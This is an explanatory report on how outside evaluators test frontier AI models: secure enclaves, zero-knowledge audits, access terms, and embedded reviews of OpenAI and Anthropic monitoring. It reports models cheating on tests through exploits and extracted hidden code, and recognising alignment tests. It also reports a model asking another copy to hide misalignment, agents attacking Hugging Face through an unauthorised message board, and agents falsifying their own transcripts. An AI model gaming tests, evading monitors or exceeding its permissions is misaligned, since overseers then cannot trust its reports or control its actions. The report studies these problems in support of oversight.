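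In 2024, OpenMined tried an H100 enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential tests, so no real secrets were at risk.

Agreeing on and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Trask and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was getting two organisations to approve a computation. Participants also said they had to deal with too much technical detail and wanted something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser.

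Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on 27 August 2026. AVERI ran one evaluation using confidential prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

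*Double Blind Evals* (2026), the technical report on the project, explains that the enclave ran on H100 hardware in Google's own cloud. The evaluators used it to keep their questions from the company that owned both the model and the computers. This prevents a developer from training its next model on the questions, or from preparing for them as Meta reportedly did with the Japanese regulators' searches. However, the model still received the prompts, so it could have recognised them as a test.

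Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model and was about a year old by then, although the developers describe it as "frontier-class". The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can protect real secrets from each other during an evaluation, but weaker evidence that the method works for the largest models, which may need many processors at once. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that enclaves on graphics processors didn't support using more than one processor, and Trask and colleagues warn that communication between processors could leak information about the model.

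The evaluators in this pilot also had black-box access, so they learned about the model only from its responses to prompts. An enclave could in principle run a probe on activations or search a training dataset, the cases where ordinary access is riskiest for developers.

Good Ventures lists a two-year, $10.9 million grant to OpenMined for using enclaves to evaluate frontier models. In March 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to work with OpenMined on confidential evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

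### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The auditor relies on mathematics and doesn't have to trust a chip maker. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) applied these proofs to AI audits in a system called ZkAudit.

The company first publishes a *commitment* to its training data and another to the finished weights. A commitment is a short code calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the file, but if the company later substitutes a different file, the code won't match. The company also publishes a proof that training on the committed data produced the committed weights.

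The auditor then sends a function to run on the data and weights, such as one that checks whether a copyrighted image appears in the training data. The company computes the answer and proves that it used the committed files. The auditor checks the proof and learns the answer but nothing else about the data or weights, although ZkAudit does reveal the model's architecture.

ZkAudit's proof of training shows how the developer trained the model, which an enclave that only runs a test can't do. But such proofs take a lot of computation. Schnabl and colleagues say that systems that prove a model's outputs this way are orders of magnitude slower than their enclave.

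The models in the ZkAudit experiments were also small. According to *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), they included the image classifier MobileNet v2 and a recommendation model. The audits included checks for censorship and copyright violations.

Other projects address parts of the problem. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) covers early measurements of which training steps take the most computing resources to prove, and a system that proves a decision tree was trained under fairness constraints. Researchers have also built proof systems for language model outputs, including zkLLM and zkGPT (2025), both of which appear in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025). Tlaie and Farrell wrote in 2025 that it was not yet known whether these methods would scale to the most advanced language models.

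A valid proof can still mislead an auditor. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a typical proof as showing that a model has some property on a given test dataset. If the company saw that dataset before it committed to a model, it could have trained the model to pass that test and behave differently elsewhere. The proof would be correct, but the auditor would learn little about how the model treats anyone outside the dataset.

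### Checking that the audited model is the one in use

Godinot and colleagues proved that an audit offers little assurance if the company can swap the model afterwards. Schnabl and colleagues' system can prevent this if the company also serves customers from an enclave. Before answering any prompts, the enclave checks the model's fingerprint against the audit record and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed record that links it to the audited model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a similar Microsoft service, with a public policy that lists the permitted versions of the model and system prompt.

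Without such records, outsiders have to compare outputs. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) does this with a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how much the two sets of answers differ. If two samples from the same model would rarely differ by that much, the auditor concludes that the service is running something else. The auditor needs only text from the service, plus a trusted source of answers for comparison. The researchers validated the test on a million answers from five models, including compressed and watermarked versions.

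*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used this test on unofficial resellers of well-known models. On mathematics and science questions, the models that one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave answers that differed statistically from those of OpenAI's official service. The researchers caution that passing the test doesn't certify a reseller as honest, because the test covers only the answers they sampled.

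A dishonest provider can make detection harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines providers that recognise benchmark questions and answer those with the real model, or that switch models at random. If a provider uses a cheaper model for 5 per cent of requests, an auditor who sends 80 prompts will get about four answers from it and won't know which four.

A simple comparison may also mistake an honest provider's settings for a different model, because providers choose settings that affect the answers, such as the *temperature*, which controls how random the output is. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for this by having the auditor calculate how likely the advertised model was to produce each answer. The auditor needs that model's weights, which rules out closed models unless the developer helps.

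*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often a black-box test confuses a change of settings with a change of model. The test flagged 78 per cent of cases in which the provider had used a different model, and only 8 per cent of those with a small change in temperature. But it also flagged 61 per cent of cases in which the model was the same and only its reasoning effort had changed. An auditor who relied on this test would often accuse a company of swapping models when it had only changed a setting.

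For a closed frontier model, an evaluator could save answers from the audit and compare them with the released product's answers. But the company may have trained the model further or added a safety filter after the audit, so a difference wouldn't prove deception. A matching fingerprint would be much stronger evidence that the audited and released models are the same, but the evaluator can't get one without the company's cooperation.

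### Questions fixed in advance

The code interface, the enclave and the zero-knowledge proof all protect secrets by having the parties agree on a calculation before it runs. This suits an auditor who wants to check a specific claim. If a company says its model gives toxic answers to fewer than 3 per cent of a set of prompts, an enclave can test the claim without exposing the prompts or the model, and the signed record would be more reliable than the company's own report.

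An audit that returns only a total is much less suitable for finding an unknown fault than for measuring a known one. In Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing game, the auditor discovered that some models favoured Anthropic's researchers by noticing that the models kept inventing users who worked there. Nobody would have written a program to count such users without already suspecting the bias. In Schnabl and colleagues' experiment, the toxicity rate of 2.4 per cent amounts to 12 answers out of 500, but the auditor couldn't read those 12 to see what they had in common.

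The auditor could keep submitting new programs, but each one needs approval. If every round took 28 minutes, as in OpenMined's first pilot, 50 follow-up questions would take more than 23 hours of meetings. Real reviews would probably take longer, since that pilot involved only public models and data. The developer could save time by approving broader programs, but it would have less control over what leaves the server.

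An automated auditor could also run inside the enclave, reading the raw answers, following up anything suspicious and sending out only a written report. The developer and evaluator would need to agree on how to check the report for secrets without letting the developer remove unwelcome findings. The evaluator would also depend on the automated auditor's judgement, and in the auditing games such auditors often ignored useful tools or misread good evidence. OpenMined's pilots didn't test this kind of search, so an evaluator looking for an unknown fault still needs to see much more of the model's behaviour than anyone has yet used these prototypes to reveal.

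## The record of outside evaluations run from a distance

Outside evaluators usually work without any of these prototypes. A developer gives them access to a model through an API, and they test it remotely. The results appear in their own report or in the *system card*, the document a developer publishes with a new model. Some evaluators also describe the terms they worked under, and some developers answer surveys about those terms.

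### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. OpenAI provided:

- the final checkpoint, through an API
- a "railfree" version, which doesn't refuse requests
- the raw chain of thought
- a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's software for running models as coding agents
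- updated answers to a questionnaire about the company's models and practices.

METR had the final checkpoint, so its results apply to the finished model rather than an earlier version that OpenAI later changed. The railfree version removes the problem of refusals, which leave it unclear whether the model can do a task. The guide helps with the *harness*, the software that lets a model use tools, keep track of its work and retry failed steps. A better harness may let a model finish a long task it would otherwise fail.

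METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *50 per cent time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR treated cheating. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal details of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

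| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. An evaluator who received only a total score, as in Schnabl and colleagues' enclave, might have counted the cheating as success and put the horizon above 270 hours. METR avoided that error because it could examine what the model had done. But more access to the model probably wouldn't have produced a reliable figure, because METR needed tasks the model couldn't cheat on.

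METR relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks and couldn't fully automate AI research. That conclusion therefore depends partly on figures from OpenAI, the model's developer.

### What evaluators learn from the chain of thought

METR could have found some of the cheating without the chain of thought, by looking for exploits in the submitted programs. But METR also observed that the model was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment during the test. It needed the chain of thought to report this, because it could at best have inferred it from the model's actions alone.

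OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a case where a model's reasoning changed how its test scores could be interpreted. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, by leading it to believe that OpenAI might remove some of its abilities or block its release if it scored well. The model scored 100 per cent on two versions of the test and 99.6 per cent on another, so its answers gave almost no sign of sandbagging. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52 per cent of these samples, and in none of the comparison cases.

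Apollo could have reported from the answers alone that GPT-5.5 doesn't sandbag when it has a reason to. The reasoning shows that the model often recognises the test, which limits the claim to its behaviour in such tests. According to OpenAI, METR and Apollo have had access to reasoning in their evaluations of its models since GPT-5.

This evidence is useful only if a model writes down what it is actually considering. METR credits OpenAI for avoiding training against the chain of thought, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. But an evaluator can't tell from a transcript how a developer trained the model, and would need outside-the-box access to information such as training records to check.

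### When visible misbehaviour is good news

OpenAI also told METR about incidents involving the model, including some in which it tried to have another copy of itself hide signs of misalignment. OpenAI reported that deception and efforts to bypass restrictions had become more frequent.

METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had caught the model misbehaving through extensive monitoring of its internal use and had shared what it found. METR inferred that OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

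OpenAI can only report the attempts its monitoring caught, so the incidents don't reveal what share of all attempts those were. OpenAI would have had five incidents to report if the model had tried to conceal something five times and been caught every time, or if it had tried 20 times and succeeded 15 times. To tell these cases apart, METR could plant known misbehaviour in OpenAI's internal systems and count how much of it the monitoring caught. METR says a traditional evaluation before release can't establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

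### What OpenAI could have blocked

METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the post for confidential material and wouldn't judge the post's conclusions about safety. METR reports that the review led to no changes in the post's conclusions or tone, and that it could freely publish anything that depended only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

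METR's account is good evidence that OpenAI didn't alter this post, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened if METR had found something more damaging, because the informal understanding has no legal force.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Under one of them, a tester must get written approval before publishing, and anything the tester produced with a non-public model is confidential. A model is non-public if OpenAI hasn't released that version by the proposed publication date. Results from a version without refusals could therefore stay confidential long after the ordinary version is released, because the public never gets the version the tester used. The tester can rerun the tests on the released model, but that model's refusals may hide the abilities the first tests revealed.

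Another excerpt makes the contract's terms confidential. An evaluator bound by that clause needs OpenAI's permission to tell readers what the contract allowed it to do. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so they may not match METR's agreement.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses companies rather than individual models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly the technology was advancing. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

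METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents had the means, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but couldn't make them highly robust against security and monitoring.

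METR learned about those safeguards mostly from what the companies told it, although it also used findings from an exercise in which its staff worked inside Anthropic.

The companies had no right to approve the pilot's public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. These terms didn't carry over to all of METR's work with OpenAI, which had a right of approval over the later GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. Readers can therefore be more confident that no company suppressed a conclusion it disliked in the pilot report than in that evaluation.

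The companies could still redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims without any note in the text, so readers cannot assume that a passage without a note is complete.

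Each company could also withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so companies other than the four named may have begun the process and left. Suppose that one company in five has a serious problem, and that half of the companies with one would withdraw to keep it quiet. The share with a serious problem would then fall from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent among the companies that remain, and an accurate report on them could still make the industry look safer than it is.

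METR also depends on good relations with the companies, and it says this influenced its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so a lack of criticism of one company is not a sign that it is safer than the others.

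Most of these terms tend to remove bad news. The finding that small rogue deployments were plausible was published despite them, which makes it harder to dismiss. Readers have to trust METR more to accept the more reassuring finding, that agents couldn't make such deployments highly robust. METR had seen the redacted material when it reached both conclusions.

### How deep and how long

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, compares nine companies using public documents and a survey. The survey asks for the deepest access that any outside evaluator had before a model's release. The options, from shallowest to deepest, are:

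1. the ordinary API with its usual filters
2. an API with the safety filters off
3. a *helpful-only* model, with no filters and no training to refuse harmful requests
4. a fine-tuning interface without safety checks
5. direct access to activations or weights.

| Company and model | Deepest access reported | Longest continuous access | Did outside tests finish before broad internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
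| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Helpful-only model, with the chain of thought for evaluators who needed it | 2 to 3 weeks | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | API with safety filters off | 2 to 3 weeks | Not specified |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Helpful-only model | Not specified | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Pre-release checkpoints, with the full chain of thought for alignment tests | Not specified | Not specified |

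Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing of its model. The index found no public information about such testing at xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

None of the companies reported giving evaluators fine-tuning or activation access, so none reported reaching Charnock and colleagues' AL2. The evaluator with the longest access had two to three weeks, or 10 to 15 business days, which is also short of the 20 that AL1 requires, and others may have had less.

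The Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, the one before this, reported different terms for several companies. Google's longest access period was three to five weeks, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI said that unnamed evaluators had used a helpful-only version of Grok 4 for more than five weeks. Z.ai had given a Chinese government-linked academy a helpful-only model with no limit on queries. By July 2026, Google's longest period had shrunk, xAI's terms were no longer public and Z.ai had no outside testing to report. Meta, which had not mentioned outside testing before, now listed eight organisations that had tested its model or advised on the work. Access changed from one model to the next, so an evaluator couldn't count on keeping its earlier terms.

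OpenAI, Google and Meta all said that evaluators could send more queries than ordinary customers, up to a cap, but none said what the cap was. At 1,000 queries a day for 15 days, an evaluator would have about a 22 per cent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 queries. Limits on use can also lead evaluators to underestimate a model's ability. In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, which OpenAI cites, increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

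OpenAI's answer about timing is relevant to the invented case, in which the model worked on company code for four months before anyone outside tested it. If evaluators finish only after broad internal use has begun, their warning comes too late to prevent any harm the model has already done inside the company. Outside tests may also miss late changes. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it made very minor fine-tuning changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round of safety tests, and that the model card's summary didn't mention those changes.

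*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers thirteen companies and found that only some let outside evaluators test their models before release. Companies often published too little about their own tests for outsiders to reproduce them. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, only IBM gave outside bodies such as auditors access to its training data. Without such access, an evaluator would struggle to check whether the test questions were in a model's training data, and the index found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its evaluations.

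### Government institutes and non-profits

The government institutes have had especially deep access to companies' safety filters. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse from May 2025. OpenAI gave the institute helpful-only models, unreleased versions of its safeguards and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let the testers read the chain of thought of the models that monitor users' conversations. It switched off selected protections for them and stopped the system from banning their accounts. The two teams met about once a week. The UK AI Security Institute has confirmed that both OpenAI and Anthropic gave it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of safeguards.

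The institute's access was better suited to finding weaknesses than to estimating how easily an outsider would find them. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. A tester who can read a monitor's reasoning can find out why it caught one attack and adjust the next, instead of guessing. Real attackers have none of this access, so a successful attack by the institute doesn't show that a member of the public could have found it. Towards the end of the project, developing an attack that worked across many requests set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished.

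This work continued for months and covered two product launches, although OpenAI reported that the longest continuous access for GPT-5 was two to three weeks. The survey question covers only testing before a particular release, so it can miss longer projects.

Early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent helped staff at the US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, understand the system's design before they attacked the released version. OpenAI later gave both institutes GPT-5.4-Cyber so they could test its cyber abilities and safeguards.

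METR's access differed from the other evaluators' in kind rather than amount, because each received what it needed to answer its own questions. The four companies told METR how they used and monitored their models internally, which matters more for judging rogue deployments than knowing how a biology filter works. METR (2026) also used non-public material from Anthropic to review the part of the company's February risk report arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research.

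The public may learn less from the government tests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators preferred to keep their full findings private, citing some tests by the US and UK institutes as examples. The index also listed only the UK institute as an outside tester of Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Apollo had tested Anthropic's earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 as well.

Evaluators also differ in their financial ties to the companies, mostly among the private ones. OpenAI listed METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties to it, but not Apollo, SecureBio or Irregular, which also tested GPT-5.5 or an earlier version of the model. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, though companies give it access and tokens. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says payment never depends on the results. A paid evaluator may still want to be hired again,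 and even an unpaid one needs the company's permission to test its next model.

### The developers' reasons and standards

OpenAI says it invites outsiders to test its models because they can find problems its own staff missed, reduce the risk that the company merely confirms what it already believes, and give the public more reason to trust its results. Besides these independent tests, it asks experts to try a model on tasks from their own field and sometimes has outsiders review its methods.

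OpenAI used this last approach for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. It ran experiments to learn how dangerous the model could become if someone fine-tuned it to cause harm. Few outsiders have the equipment and skills to repeat those experiments, so reviewers read the methods and results and recommended changes. OpenAI published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others. Reviewers who only read about an experiment can find flaws in its design, but they may miss mistakes in how staff carried it out.

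The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop AI models, makes a similar distinction. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three purposes of outside assessment:

- *Confirmation* means checking the developer's tests and reasoning. It may need access to the model to repeat a test, along with the original prompts, scoring rules and results.
- *Robustness* means testing the model by different methods, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. It usually needs more hands-on access, sometimes to a version with less safety training.
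- *Supplementation* means adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

The forum wants developers to provide "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect training data and weights. The minimum-information rule makes sense for confirmation, because both sides know which claim the assessor is checking. It is harder to apply to a search for unknown faults, since nobody knows in advance which information will be necessary. The developer also has to decide what counts as the minimum, and it may benefit if the evaluator finds nothing. Granting Apollo's request for the same access as the developer's own testers would leave less of that decision to the developer.

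OpenAI's 2026 standards focus on reporting. Evaluators should state which claim a test supports, describe the model, harness, safeguards and budget, and explain how they checked for problems such as cheating, refusals and sandbagging. OpenAI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, where human reviewers found that some apparent successes were cheating. Correcting for this cut the estimated time horizon, a measure of how long a task the model can handle, from about 13 hours to about 6.

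These are sound rules for interpreting a score, but OpenAI's list of details to report omits what information the evaluator requested and didn't receive, and who had the right to approve the report. An evaluator could follow every item and leave readers unaware that the developer could have blocked its conclusions. METR included a note about OpenAI's legal rights over the GPT-5.6 Sol post, although the list would have allowed METR to leave it out.

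## Case reports from evaluators working inside AI companies

METR would have to test OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company to find out how much misbehaviour it misses. An *embedded assessment* allows this kind of work. Charnock and colleagues define it as giving independent evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who assess similar risks, usually in the developer's own offices.

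### Why evaluators want to be on the premises

A developer can often grant deep access more safely if the evaluator works in its offices. A remote evaluator needs a login that someone could steal, while an evaluator on site can use a company laptop in a locked room. Charnock and colleagues consider this deeper, secure access the main benefit of embedding evaluators, and much of the rest of their case depends on it.

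Some risks also exist only in a company's live systems. Whether a monitor catches a misbehaving agent depends on which of the agent's actions reach the monitor, what the agent has permission to do, and who reads the alerts. A developer could copy this setup for a remote evaluator, but the evaluator would struggle to verify the copy's accuracy, and the copy would go out of date whenever staff changed a tool or a model. After working at Anthropic, METR described a flaw it had found there as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

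An evaluator on site can ask the engineer who built a monitor why a log has a gap, then compare the answer with other records. If an incident happens, the contracts and logins for an investigation are already in place. Finding a weakness early may also save the company money. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the incident temporarily slowed its model development and was very costly.

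Evaluators also want to see models before training ends. Reasoning about working against the developer may become visible halfway through training and then disappear because the model has learned to phrase it innocently or has stopped writing it down. An outsider who receives only the final version would see no sign that this reasoning had appeared. During one stage of OpenAI's o3 training, the rate at which the model's output mentioned being tested rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. Someone with only the finished model could measure the final rate but not find out which part of the training had raised it.

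These are good reasons to expect embedded evaluators to learn more, but the evidence comes from a few engagements with no remote team working alongside for comparison. Some of the benefits also don't require evaluators to work on site. A developer could share intermediate checkpoints through an API, as it does finished models. Charnock and colleagues suggest that early pilots could start with the developer running the evaluator's tests on its own checkpoints.

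### What developers stand to lose

Embedded evaluators may accidentally overhear conversations and see screens unrelated to the assessment, and employees may tell them informally about concerns they haven't raised with management. Developers can seat evaluators away from unrelated work and require a *cooling-off period* before an evaluator joins a competitor. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators under such a restriction might be less of a risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival. However, Reuters reported in October 2026 that companies feared evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

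An evaluator's notes can also become evidence in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a US federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. While assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing evaluators. Charnock and colleagues think developers will largely have to accept the risk, since an assessment can't provide assurance unless it can also reveal problems.

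The work takes up staff time for both developers and evaluators. Developers have to vet evaluators, escort them and answer their questions, and testing a live monitor may set off false alarms. Few organisations are qualified to do these reviews, so a team that spends four months at one company may have to drop other evaluations.

### Seven choices to settle before an assessment

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven choices. The first concerns the risks of AI that companies use internally, while the other six apply to embedded assessments in general.

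| Choice | Options | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what agents can do; the alignment of models | All three, as a minimum |
| Sources of information | Infrastructure, staff and documents | All three, on a par with comparable employees |
| Length | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | At the developer's discretion; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | Until continuous access is feasible, scheduled reviews plus extra ones after serious events |
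| Terms | Access rights; security; the evaluator's independence; legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
| Public disclosure | Nothing; a statement that the review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Escalation of serious findings | No set procedure; a senior safety employee; the board or a similar body; a government body | The senior employee first, then the board |

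Staff can explain unwritten practices, and logs record events independently of anyone's account, so evaluators can use each to find errors in the other. However, employees who know that evaluators are present may hold back in interviews or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators can't see. Charnock and colleagues want the developer to provide any further information evaluators request or give them a specific reason for refusing.

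It is hard to judge how long evaluators will need access before anyone has looked at the systems. A fixed period lets both sides plan, but evaluators who make an unexpected discovery in the last week may have to choose between pursuing it and finishing the agreed work. With a flexible period, the two sides may disagree about when the evaluators have enough evidence. Continuous access avoids both problems and lets evaluators keep up with systems that change often. But it may also make them too friendly with the people they assess, so Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who don't work at the company periodically review the findings.

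Timing affects how representative the findings are. A company that chooses when evaluators visit can invite them when it expects a good result, and one that knows the date can tidy its records first. Reviews after serious events depend on the company reporting those events, since outsiders often can't see them. Unannounced visits would avoid these problems, but they are hard to combine with vetting and managed devices.

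Formal escalation gives evaluators a way to pursue a finding that a company ignores. A senior employee might play down bad news, and a board can help only if it is independent enough to disagree with management and has the power to make management act. Charnock and colleagues want serious unresolved cases to reach a government body eventually, but expect this to be hard to arrange while companies can decline to take part.

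### Three completed assessments

METR carried out the first embedded assessment at Anthropic. It then worked at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, on two overlapping projects: a review of how OpenAI monitors its agents and an inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the inquiry in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

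| | Anthropic's monitoring | OpenAI's monitoring | Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One | Two | Three |
| Time in 2026 | Three weeks, in March | 21 July to 11 August | Six days between 29 July and 16 August |
| Systems and data | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | Internal code and documentation | Transcripts and messages supplied by OpenAI |
| Staff | – | Some technical staff | Nine researchers in some depth |
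| Supervision | – | Escorts, and OpenAI devices that never left the premises | No direct access to infrastructure data; OpenAI supplied datasets on request |
| Publication | Public report, with redactions | Broad summary, with a 61-page private report | Detailed report, from which OpenAI could redact non-public information |

At Anthropic, METR's researcher tried to defeat part of the monitoring and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. Anthropic fixed one of them within 24 hours of METR identifying it. METR's public report doesn't describe a procedure in case Anthropic refused to fix the others, or mention any test of how staff respond when the monitoring raises an alarm. The pilot is good evidence that one outsider can find real faults in three weeks, but a monitor with no known faults could still fail if nobody acted on its alerts.

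METR and Redwood also found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they said they hadn't verified this. Their assessment covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so their findings were already partly out of date when they left. A continuous assessment would have let them test the repairs.

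The public learned much less than OpenAI did. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information, and they couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. If the summary doesn't mention a safeguard, readers therefore can't infer anything from the omission. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

The monitoring review ended on 11 August, but CNA did not report the findings until 22 October, ten weeks later. In September, Charnock and colleagues still counted the Hugging Face inquiry as the second embedded assessment, although the monitoring review had begun eight days before that inquiry.

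### The Hugging Face inquiry

OpenAI, METR and Redwood agreed on the inquiry's terms on 29 July. The investigators would answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed to the misbehaviour. The first six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

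Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents recognised that this was outside their assigned task. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

OpenAI planned a single two-day visit, and the conclusions would have been weaker if the investigators hadn't returned twice. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample is a poor basis for estimating what share of the agents on the board joined the attack, because it favours those that did. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the board at all and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already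 in the first set. In total, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files.

The investigators could compare the message board with the agents' transcripts to check whether OpenAI had given them nearly everything. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. On the third visit, they also learned that a recurring word in the messages, which they had thought referred to a phase of a project, was the name of one of the agents coordinating the others.

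### Conclusions the limits put out of reach

The investigators couldn't query the main model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read the reasons the agents wrote down, but they couldn't rerun the model with one thing changed to see whether those reasons had caused the behaviour. They also couldn't test whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, though that question was outside the agreed scope anyway.

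Wijk and colleagues can't explain where the behaviour came from. One researcher said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might be why they accepted assignments from one another. The terms of their inquiry didn't allow Wijk and colleagues to investigate this, and OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained and used the model.

The terms also limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. Wijk and colleagues couldn't assess whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. They made no finding on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, or whether the company's planned repairs were adequate. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume such tests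 would need answers to all these questions.

Even the records weren't fully reliable. The investigators found that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Every case they found was a small and obvious trial, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones designed to be harder to detect. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity.

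The most serious problem was the amount of text. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. The team had three people and six days, so it had to hand most of the analysis to AI agents. OpenAI raised the team's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens each, one pass through all of them would take nearly three hours at the old limit and about 16 minutes at the new one.

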